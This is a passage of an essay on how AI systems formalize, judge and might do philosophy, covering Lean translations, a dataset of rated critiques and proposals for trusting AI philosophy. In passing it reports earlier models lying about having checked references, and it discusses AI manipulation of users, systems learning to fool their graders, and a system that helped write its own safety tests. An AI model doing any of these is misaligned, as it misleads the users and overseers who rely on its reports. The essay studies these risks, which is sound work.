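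Singh drew up eight tests from moral intuitions and the literature. Singh's version passed all eight, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singh also used the tests to guide the work. The bigger problem is that a person has to write the maxim. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" passes because few people have that name, and Isabelle cannot establish that the name is morally irrelevant.

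Formalizing Kant's other formulations also requires choices. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which covers the rule against treating people merely as means, uses two readings of being treated as a means.

### Can AI find new impossibility theorems?

There seems to be no published machine-checked version of Arrhenius's theorems, although Thomas's proofs are only a few lines each and should be easy to formalize. The closest work is in neighbouring fields. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) covers ways of combining votes, and *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker--Debreu--Koopmans* (2026) proves when a person's preferences can be represented by a sum of separate utilities.

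AI systems might also discover theorems. A writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argued that proofs are a promising part of philosophy for AI because people can check them. The writer then asked three sessions of Anthropic's Claude for new impossibility proofs, with different guidance each time:

- One proof was meant to show that being uncertain between moral theories is no escape from Arrhenius's result. The writer found this somewhat interesting, but obvious.
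- Another concerned theories that care about both total welfare and the worst individual complaints. The writer found it uninteresting because the definition of a complaint did all the work.
- The third showed that an AI system cannot meet five reasonable-looking requirements. It was a special case of a theorem that Sen had proved in 1970, about a conflict between individual liberty and satisfying everyone's preferences.

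Claude noticed the weaknesses of the last two by itself. A commenter found that the first proof included an unused axiom and that another axiom contained an "e.g.", which does not belong in a formal statement. The commenter also pointed out that the writer's own summary of Harsanyi's theorem left out the assumption about society's preferences.

This was a quick trial with a single judge, who had not checked the proofs carefully. The post did not specify which model produced them, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026, which may well do much better. Benzmüller worked with Claude throughout his Lean formalization of the recent results on Gödel's argument, but the axioms and open questions already existed. The writer on the forum thought the mathematics in such proofs is usually easy, and the hard part is finding a set of principles whose conflict would teach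 people something new.

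## How well AI systems formalize and judge philosophical arguments

In mathematics, AI systems now write formal proofs that would have taken people years. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math reports that the work took its agents 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

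AI systems find new proofs too. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October with 337 results on open problems, and that the average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the writing so bad that she thought nobody could read it without an AI's help. Bad writing matters less when a proof is in Lean, because people can rely on the theorem without reading the proof.

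They do have to read the statement of the theorem. In Lean, Fermat's Last Theorem looks like this:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Someone who knows that ℕ stands for the natural numbers can check in a minute that this is what Fermat claimed. If the translator had forgotten the condition `0 < a`, the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept no proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. With `c < a` as an extra condition, for example, the theorem is trivial and takes only a few lines to prove.

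Systems that are better at finding proofs remove only a small part of the difficulty of judging philosophical arguments. Most of these arguments are more like Anna's argument about her promise than like Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof. Anna's proof took one line, and everything doubtful about her argument was in the translation and the premises.

### Translations that compile and translations that are right

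A translation into Lean compiles if every symbol in it is defined and the symbols fit together grammatically. A computer can check this, but someone still has to judge whether the translation is faithful to the original.

A translation can compile without being correct. In *ProofNet*, Azerbayev and colleagues (2023) asked Codex, an early OpenAI model, to translate theorems from undergraduate textbooks into Lean. Adding similar statements from Lean's library to the request raised the share of translations that compiled from 24 to 45 per cent, but raised the share that people judged correct only from 13 to 16 per cent. Codex is long obsolete, so these figures don't show what current models can do. But even in the Formal Atlas of 2026, a wrong version of Montague's "necessarily" compiled.

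Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, list several ways in which researchers have tried to measure faithfulness:

- They compare the meaning of each formal step with the meaning of the original step. This is the most direct test, but it needs a judge who understands both.
- They produce several translations and test whether each implies the others. Lean can check the implications, but translators who all misread a sentence in the same way will agree with one another.
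- They compare which steps depend on which. This can reveal a translation that reaches the right conclusion by a different route.
- They reword the original, or put a mistake into it. The rewording should make no difference to the formal version, and the mistake should still be there.

The last test is useful because a system built to get proofs through Lean may correct an argument without telling anyone. Suppose a student writes that if n² is even then n is even, "because the square root of an even number is always even". The conclusion is true for whole numbers, but the reason is false, since the square root of 2 isn't a whole number. If the system proves the conclusion by a better method and reports success, the student will think the original reason was correct.

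LeanSide, a tool for undergraduates, is meant to avoid this. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models divide it into small statements, translate each into Lean, and try to prove the ones that need proof. They then translate the Lean back into ordinary language, which the tool displays beside the student's own words so that someone who knows no Lean can see how it interpreted each step. Guo and colleagues tried it in a classroom and studied how 23 participants used the feedback. One weakness of this method is that the language model translating the Lean back could describe a faulty formal step in the student's original words, which would hide the fault.

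Philosophers often leave premises out, so anyone translating their arguments also has to supply the missing premises. Suppose Anna says, "I was under pressure, so my promise isn't binding." A system could add the rule that no promise made under pressure is binding. Or it could add a weaker rule, that a promise isn't binding if the person would never have made it without the pressure, and the claim that Anna wouldn't have made hers without it. Lean would accept either proof. Many people who reject the first rule might accept the second, so Anna needs to see which rule the system added.

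LeanSide marks a step green once Lean has verified it, but it marks every assumption green automatically, because students may assume whatever they like. This is fine for an exercise where the teacher has set the assumptions. But in philosophy most of the disagreement is about the assumptions, so a screen full of green marks could make people think the software had checked more than it had.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

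A good example of a misread argument comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. The argument is meant to refute a principle usually credited to David Hume, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

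One critique in the dataset objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so somebody who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. On a scale from 0 to 1, three expert raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The model's explanation included the point that the premise describes a belief, but still treated the "ought" inside the belief as enough to refute the argument.

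The same misreading would produce a bad translation. In a faithful version, `Marry` stands for the claim that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and `Believes` applies to whatever Aunt Dahlia believes:

```
theorem dahlia (Marry : Prop) (Believes : Prop → Prop)
    (p1 : Believes Marry)
    (p2 : ∀ q : Prop, Believes q → q) :
    Marry :=
  p2 Marry p1
```

Nobody had asked Opus 4 for a formal version, but the critique it praised would be correct about this one:

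```
theorem dahlia_misread (Marry : Prop)
    (p1 : Marry) :
    Marry :=
  p1
```

Lean accepts both proofs, and both have the right conclusion. But the second assumes what it is supposed to prove, because `Believes` is missing from premise 1. A person who compares that premise with the English can see this at once, but a test that checks only whether the file compiles would miss it.

The faithful version also helps show where the "ought" comes from. Premise 2 covers every claim q, so it implies that if Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then he ought to marry her. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

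Lean can't determine whether premise 2 therefore counts as an "ought" claim. For that, somebody would need a test that separates "ought" claims from factual ones, and the logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 how hard it is to find one. His argument resembles Church's refutation of Ayer. Consider the sentence "it is raining or Bertie ought to marry Madeline":

- If this is an "ought" claim, it follows from the purely factual claim that it is raining.
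- If it is a factual claim, then together with another factual claim, that it is not raining, it implies that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

Either way, an "ought" follows from an "is". So a philosopher can agree with the raters about Aunt Dahlia and still think that Hume's principle is false, or at least that nobody has stated it properly.

### How closely models agree with the experts

Cooper and her colleagues wanted to make AI better at what they call conceptual questions. These questions have no known answer or accepted method of finding one, but people can make progress on them by arguing. The researchers think people can agree more easily about the quality of an argument than about the answer, especially when they know what has already been said.

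One of their examples concerns approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. A short text in its favour says that voters can be honest without having to think strategically. A critique describes Alice, who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. She would naturally vote for both A and B, but if she is sure that C will lose, she does better to vote for A alone. Four raters gave this critique overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35, and all thought it was correct but did limited damage to the case for approval voting. People who prefer different voting systems could agree on that. This is one example that the researchers chose to print, so it shows only that such agreement is possible.

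The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The raters scored each critique on several criteria, including how central its target is to the text, how strongly it damages that target, whether it is correct, and how clear it is. They then gave it an overall score.

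To test a model, the researchers had it rate the critiques and compared its ranking with Emery Cooper's. If she gave two critiques of the same text 0.05 and 0.95, a model that put them in the wrong order got an error of 0.9. If she gave them 0.4 and 0.5, the wrong order cost only 0.1, and the right order always cost nothing. These are some of the average errors, most of which have a margin of about 0.02 either way:

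| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

GPT-5 got about 23 per cent of the pairs wrong, with large differences counting for more than small ones, whereas random guessing gets half wrong. Its separate scores were off by an average of about 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 clearly did better than chance, but not well enough for anyone to rely on a single rating.

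Newer and larger models usually did better, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia. The benefit of reasoning is less clear. When Cooper and colleagues compared the same model with and without extra "thinking" before its answer, the differences were small and went in both directions. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess is that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and that the training carries over poorly to philosophy. But three of the four best judges, GPT-5, o3-pro and o3, are reasoning models, and such training may well have helped them in ways that this comparison doesn't show.

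The results have other limits:

- They measure agreement with one person. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, far more than anyone else.
- Cooper went back over her biggest disagreements with the best models. This probably corrected some mistakes of hers, but it may also have moved her ratings closer to the models'.
- Critiques by models tend to be weak, and long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognizing the style.

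However, the researchers added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, and some that those judges had rated too highly. This makes the test harder than a random sample of arguments would be.

### Checking what a source says

A philosopher's report of an opponent's view, like a translation, may not mean what the original meant. In *Skill Issue*, Skorburg (2026) argues that philosophers should routinely have AI systems check their papers against their sources. The errors he has in mind include quotations taken out of context, overstated versions of an opponent's claims, and terms that change meaning between premises.

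Skorburg had summarized a study of a "pain axis", a direction in a language model's internal activity, as suggesting that models were more likely to press a "relief" button when this axis was activated. An AI check found that the researchers had since added controls that undermined this interpretation. Skorburg says that earlier models often checked a few references and then lied about having checked the rest, while recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much more persistent. He bases this on his own experience and did not measure it.

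Better figures are available for mathematics, where Daniel Litt ran twenty of his own published papers through an AI reviewing tool called Refine. He found that 272 of its 278 comments identified genuine issues, though this doesn't measure how many errors the tool missed. Litt was less impressed with its suggested corrections, which sometimes added a paragraph where one word would have been enough. In philosophy, an unnecessary paragraph can also introduce a claim that the author didn't mean to defend.

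### Can AI do original philosophy?

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) reports knowing of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. The closest cases are probably technical, such as the recent answers to open questions about Gödel's ontological argument.

Strohmaier, who works on both philosophy and AI at Cambridge, still expects AI to drive much of philosophical research. A question in metaphysics may depend on claims about language, knowledge or physics, and no person can follow all the connections. AI agents could formalize many published theories and search for counterexamples. He thinks decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics are among the most promising areas, because verification is possible there. This seems right for formal counterexamples, since a computer can confirm that a model satisfies a theory's axioms but violates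 one of its supposed consequences. Somebody would still need to judge the case in a counterexample like Gettier's.

The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have organized a contest to find out how good AI is at philosophy now. Their announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), invited entrants to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October. AI had to write most of each essay, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to explain their method in a separate report. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

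The contest will have competent judges, which many tests of AI writing lack, but it will measure the best work a skilled person can get out of a model, since an entrant could generate a hundred essays and submit three. The judges will not be ranking the essays against human work, because all of them are supposed to be mostly AI-written. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, praises the judges but points out that they lean towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. A strong result there would be weaker evidence of how well models handle less technical work, such as interpreting Hegel.

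AI agents may also enter without a human author, as long as a person handles the submission and gives a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a message from an agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words and was having trouble with this rule.

Expert judges may also change their standards as they learn more about AI. Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophers for three years, interviewing them and asking them to assess anonymized answers to philosophical questions. They found that the philosophers "sharpened the boundaries" of what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking as they became more familiar with AI and more impressed by its formal competence (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*).

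A critic could call this moving the goalposts, but it could also be learning. Someone who has only read fluent text that took thought to write has had no reason to distinguish fluency from thought. A study of 16 people can't separate these explanations. One way to separate them would be to ask philosophers to write down their standards before they see any answers, as Tarski set a test for definitions of truth before he gave one.

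### Pensatura

The most ambitious attempt to combine formal checking with philosophical judgment is Pensatura, an AI system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. Their 2023 paper, *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, proposed a set of tools to help human philosophers. One tool would translate arguments into formal logic. Another would find consistent sets among hundreds or thousands of claims about a subject. If two premises share a word but the tool evaluates them differently, the difference might reveal that the word has two meanings.

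Pensatura is meant to do much of the philosophy itself. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, gives the example of an AI laboratory that has to decide how much authority to give a research system, when that system helped design the tests it has passed. An entry in Pensatura's records might look something like this:

- Premises: the system passed the safety tests, and it helped to write them.
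- Conclusion: the laboratory should not yet let the system run experiments unsupervised.
- Claim of support: a test is weak evidence if the one who takes it helped to write it.
- Objection: people wrote the questions that mattered most.

The claim that the premises support the conclusion has its own entry, so people or other AI systems can defend or challenge it without disputing the premises. The records also include rival interpretations of a source and separate what its author argued from later improvements. This separation addresses the danger of silent repair if the system labels the improvements correctly.

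The prototype uses Lean to check formalized arguments and has some machinery for estimating probabilities. It needs both, because few philosophical arguments are strictly valid and hardly any have certain premises. If a valid argument has five independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that they are all true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least that probable. In the laboratory example, someone also has to estimate how strongly the premises support the conclusion, because the probability axioms don't supply that estimate. If a language model makes the estimate, it will need better judgment than Opus 4 showed about Aunt Dahlia.

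There is little evidence yet of how good Pensatura's answers are. Clay reports that the prototype is more impressive than he imagined in 2019, when he first had access to GPT-2, but he is one of its developers. He says it processes around 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and he expects this to rise to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. These figures don't measure the quality of its answers. There seems to be no published comparison of Pensatura's answers with those of philosophers, and Clay is asking philosophers to help define what would count as success. A modest first step would be to test it on arguments with known flaws, including Gödel's inconsistent manuscript and Arrhenius's original proof, with the published corrections removed from its sources.

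Clay calls the aim "philosophy on demand", high-quality philosophical judgment that arrives in time to inform important decisions. Weinberg, who published Clay's post with an introduction, is ambivalent. He doubts the view of philosophy as a search for answers, and worries about a drive towards "philosophical efficiency" and what such technology might one day replace. But he also thinks Pensatura will be philosophically important if it comes close to working.

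His first doubt is a stronger objection to replacing philosophers than to advising a laboratory. The laboratory has to decide something, and a careful answer is more useful to it than a hasty one. But if its staff read only the conclusion, and someone rewrites half of the tests a month later, they won't know whether the advice still applies until someone goes back and thinks through the premises.

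## Proposals for trusting AI philosophy that no proof can settle

Even with a system like Pensatura, a person or a language model has to judge the premises of an argument. Wei Dai thinks that leaving such judgments to AI systems won't be safe until people understand what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy well. Other writers have proposed ways to manage without that understanding.

### A machine that can always change its answer

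An ordinary Turing machine that solves a problem prints its answer and stops. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a more general kind of machine that can edit what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and its final output is correct, even if it never stops running.

In this weaker sense, a machine can solve the halting problem. Given a program, it first prints "runs forever". It then runs the program and changes its answer to "stops" if the program ever stops. The output is eventually correct for every program, but someone who still sees "runs forever" after a year doesn't know whether that answer is final.

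In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to Schmidhuber's machine. People keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive, and they can't tell when they have reached the right answer. A philosopher in 1962 could reasonably have thought that knowledge was justified true belief, without any sign that a three-page paper would change that the next year. A mathematical theorem is more like the answer "stops", which the machine prints only after the program has stopped and never needs to revise.

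The comparison is optimistic in one way, because a machine that edits forever solves nothing, and nobody has shown that philosophers would ever settle on answers. But Dai thinks philosophy may be the only general method people have for questions their other methods don't cover, such as whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern. The owners of such a machine would try to find out how it works, and if they couldn't, they would protect it. For human philosophy, protection might mean an international agreement to stop technological progress. In the discussion below the post, Dai also imagined putting the best philosophers and AI researchers somewhere safe, where they could take as long as they liked to decide what to delegate.

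### Three parts of philosophical reasoning

Another option is to train an AI system to imitate philosophers. To explain why this is hard, Dai divides what a philosopher does into three parts:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
- evaluating the existing ones
- updating a hidden mental state in response to them, which changes how the philosopher does the other two

Gettier's paper involved all three. He had to think of the man with ten coins in his pocket, and his readers had to judge that Smith lacked knowledge. Many of them probably became quicker to look for lucky guesses when someone proposed a definition of knowledge. Their later papers show only the results of that change.

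Dai accepts that a system might learn to evaluate arguments. Its developers could then search for the arguments it rates highest and ignore the other two parts. He sees no reason to be confident that this would end well. But he also thinks machine learning would struggle to capture the other parts, because there is too little training data on how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state.

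Cooper and her colleagues' results partly fit this view, since models judged critiques better than chance but tended to write weak ones. But mathematicians have hidden mental states too, and AI systems now find important proofs although nobody recorded those states. A system doesn't have to think like a mathematician if a computer can check its proofs. Philosophy has no such check, so it matters much more there whether a system revises its conclusions for good reasons.

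### Is philosophy one more science?

Timothy Williamson, who argued that knowledge has no analysis, also holds that philosophy is less exceptional than most philosophers believe. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses his view to argue against Dai:

1. Philosophy is a science, though not a natural science, and neither is mathematics. It differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another.
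2. Its methods overlap a good deal with theirs, so an AI system that can carry out their methods should be able to carry out philosophy's.
3. Philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, so many copies of an AI system could work on it at once.

The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but wanted readers to consider the opposing view. Dai objected in the comments that set theory formalizes mathematics and Solomonoff's method formalizes science, both imperfectly, while philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He asked why people understand the nature of philosophy so much less well if it is just another science.

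This objection is weaker than it looks, because scientists made great progress for centuries before Solomonoff and hardly any of them use his method today. A more damaging comment seems to be that people easily get stuck in wrong answers in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observations often don't expose mistakes. Even if Williamson is right that philosophers and physicists reason in similar ways, AI systems might still learn physics much faster, because developers can reward them for correct predictions.

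*Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), by the blogger Matthew Adelstein under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, gives a reason to expect some of this ability to carry over anyway. He wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Evolution favoured people who had children, whether or not they had true beliefs about the nature of time, but it gave them a general intelligence they can use for philosophy. Training AI systems on other tasks might have the same effect. Adelstein isn't sure of this, because better reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and a system with the wrong starting intuitions would then stay wrong. He puts the chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60 per cent.

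He also argues that people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the observable universe. A reader at Forethought replied that this knowledge comes from physics, which rests on a great deal of evidence, and that ethics is no different. The reader is right about the stars, but physicists' theories apply to distant stars as well as near ones, and it is hard to think of a well-tested theory that also implies whether the repugnant conclusion is true.

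### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith agrees with Dai that philosophy is important for AI safety, but he does not agree that people must first work out its method. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, though the essay gives only his own views. He thinks philosophy matters because people use it to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will often have to do.

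He wants AI systems to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be no single right way to extend our existing moral practices to medical experiments on pigs. People can still want AI systems to extend those practices as people would, even if nobody can describe how people would do it.

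A reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai agreed that this was possible. Another reader concluded that this would make metaphilosophy more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating to systems smarter than themselves.

"On reflection" also needs explaining. Philosophers often adjust their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith describes this as typical practice. One reader warned against making it part of the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers reject it. People who start from different judgments may also reach different conclusions.

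Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of human-like philosophy by default, since they will be able to work out how people would extend a concept. He thinks it will be harder to make sure they are disposed to reason that way.

His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but people have no clear account of when emotional rhetoric is. Suppose an AI adviser is helping Maria decide whether her mother should move into a care home. The adviser can predict that Maria will choose the home if she hears about her mother's falls first, and reject it if she hears about her mother's garden first. If manipulation requires deception, neither order is manipulative, because everything the adviser plans to say is true. If manipulation is any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, both orders are manipulative, but the adviser has to mention something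 first. Human advisers seldom face this problem because they can't predict people so well.

The adviser could ask Maria which order she considers fair, but her answer may depend on how it words the question. In other cases the adviser may have no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for any human to understand. The adviser might instead choose the order that leads to the decision Maria would be least likely to regret if she later learned about the other order. This rule is a possible explication of "not manipulative", but somebody has to judge whether it preserves what people care about.

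Carlsmith argues that people need to take the next few steps well, as they always have, but don't have to settle all such questions now or even know how they would settle them. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and they get many philosophical questions wrong without permanent damage. Developers could therefore start by building systems that don't go rogue, and then use them to work on the harder questions. Carlsmith also wants developers to collect good examples of people applying concepts to new situations in real life, and to study the conclusions AI systems reach when given a chance to reflect.

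He worries that manipulation can't wait, because the systems that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

Dai replied that feedback from human philosophers is slow and expensive, and that there is no final standard to check it against. AI systems might overtake people in most fields while remaining poor philosophers, a danger he also discussed in a June 2026 interview with Forethought. He feared that by then it would be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way out, in which the systems themselves might realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that matters. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he adds that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take several decades.

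Dai also asked whose philosophy the systems should learn. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, and he finds both imposing one tradition on everyone and reproducing all of them unacceptable. Carlsmith had compared this to the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow, and left both questions open.

Carlsmith's step-by-step approach is reasonable for mistakes that people will notice and can correct. It has difficulty with manipulation, because people are unlikely to complain if an AI system has talked them into being satisfied.

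### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog describes a way to improve AI philosophy without defining good philosophy. Human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce systems that are somewhat better than most of the graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders are supposed to reward skill, not agreement with their own views, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion would suggest bad reasoning.

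The plan assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit's work is excellent without being able to write anything like it, and Gettier's readers quickly saw the force of a counterexample they hadn't thought of. But a reader at Forethought questioned whether this holds in general. In chess, judging whether a move is the best one is about as hard as finding the best move, because both depend on every possible reply and every response to those replies. Judging a philosophical argument may be similarly hard if its strength depends on objections that nobody has raised yet.

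Small errors could also add up. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of adding a lasting mistake, the chance that twenty generations add none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If developers had used Claude Opus 4's scores to train a successor, they would have rewarded its confusion about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. In an interview with Adelstein for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

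Dai's reply to Carlsmith raises a related problem, that human evaluations don't seem safe when a superhuman system is optimizing for them. Suppose a system writes 1,000 bad arguments and a careful grader spots the mistake in 99 per cent of them. About ten get high grades. Training then makes the system more likely to write arguments with the kinds of mistake this grader misses. After several rounds the grader will find fewer mistakes, which could mean either that the system reasons better or that its mistakes have become harder to see.

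One way to reduce this danger is to include questions with provable answers and penalize the system whenever it convinces a grader of something false. The system might then learn not to exploit its graders' weaknesses, or it might learn to recognize which questions have provable answers and be careful only with those.

### Choosing methods by their record

Carl Shulman, who studies the likely effects of advanced AI, has suggested using checkable questions to choose a method for the uncheckable ones. He explained the idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-running podcast. In outline:

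1. Write down rules of reasoning in ordinary language. One rule might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data, and another to ask whether you would judge a dispute the same way if the political sides were swapped.
2. Have AI systems follow different sets of rules, and compare how well they do on questions whose answers people can find out.
3. Choose a successful set that is as small and simple as possible, so that it can't just be a list of answers.
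4. Train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
5. Apply the rules to questions that nobody can check.

Developers can already do some of this. Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, uses a model to judge whether answers follow written principles. Simple rules can also make a large difference. Shulman says only around half of the studies in prestigious journals give the same result when other scientists repeat them. Studies hold up much more often when they are Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results.

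Shulman would also set the systems harder tests, such as predicting quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. But there are few tests of this kind, and they aren't independent. When discussing how to train AI systems on long-term forecasts, he points out that a system taught the right answers about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

The plan could be useful in ethics even if it never settles a purely moral question, because moral arguments often contain factual claims or bad reasoning. Shulman's example is the old argument that a profession should exclude women because they don't want to enter it. If they didn't want to enter it, there would be no need to exclude them.

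The main worry about purely moral questions, which Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, is that the best methods for checkable questions may not be the best for uncheckable ones. Suppose a set of rules tells a system to trust simple theories over intuitions. The system does well in physics, where many people's intuition that heavy stones fall much faster than light ones is wrong, as anyone can check by dropping two stones. In population ethics, the same rules favour adding up total welfare, which is about the simplest formula there is, and ignoring the intuition against the repugnant conclusion, but there is no comparable experiment to check whether this is right.

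Suppose a second set of rules is the same, except that it puts intuitions first in ethics. Both sets have the same record on every checkable question. Shulman prefers small, simple sets, which favours the one without the exception, but the dispute is about whether ethics deserves an exception. Goodman raised the same difficulty about predictions with his example of "grue".

Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to see how anyone could be assured of the right answers if this plan fails. A reader at Forethought replied that people should still adjust for differences between the two kinds of question, and ask whether the rules are plausible in themselves. Someone else suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. Both suggestions seem sensible, but they rely on the human judgment that the plan was meant to make less important.

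### When agreement is evidence

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes checking whether AI systems trained in different ways reach the same conclusions. A reader of Dai's 2019 post had similarly suggested that researchers build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with human reasoning the models hadn't seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on an answer that most of the models rated acceptable.

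Agreement among AI systems is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose five systems each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, all five answer "yes" to a new question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of "yes" are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for a single system.

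AI systems learn from much of the same human writing, so they are less independent than the rival definitions of computability were. Shulman's plan could add some variety by giving the systems different rules, but selecting those rules with the same tests would tend to make the ones that pass more alike.

Dai also warned that the models might all fail on an entire class of philosophical problems, and that nobody would notice if the class was still unknown. Frege's readers could have tried his Law V on thousands of ordinary concepts without thinking of the one in Russell's letter.
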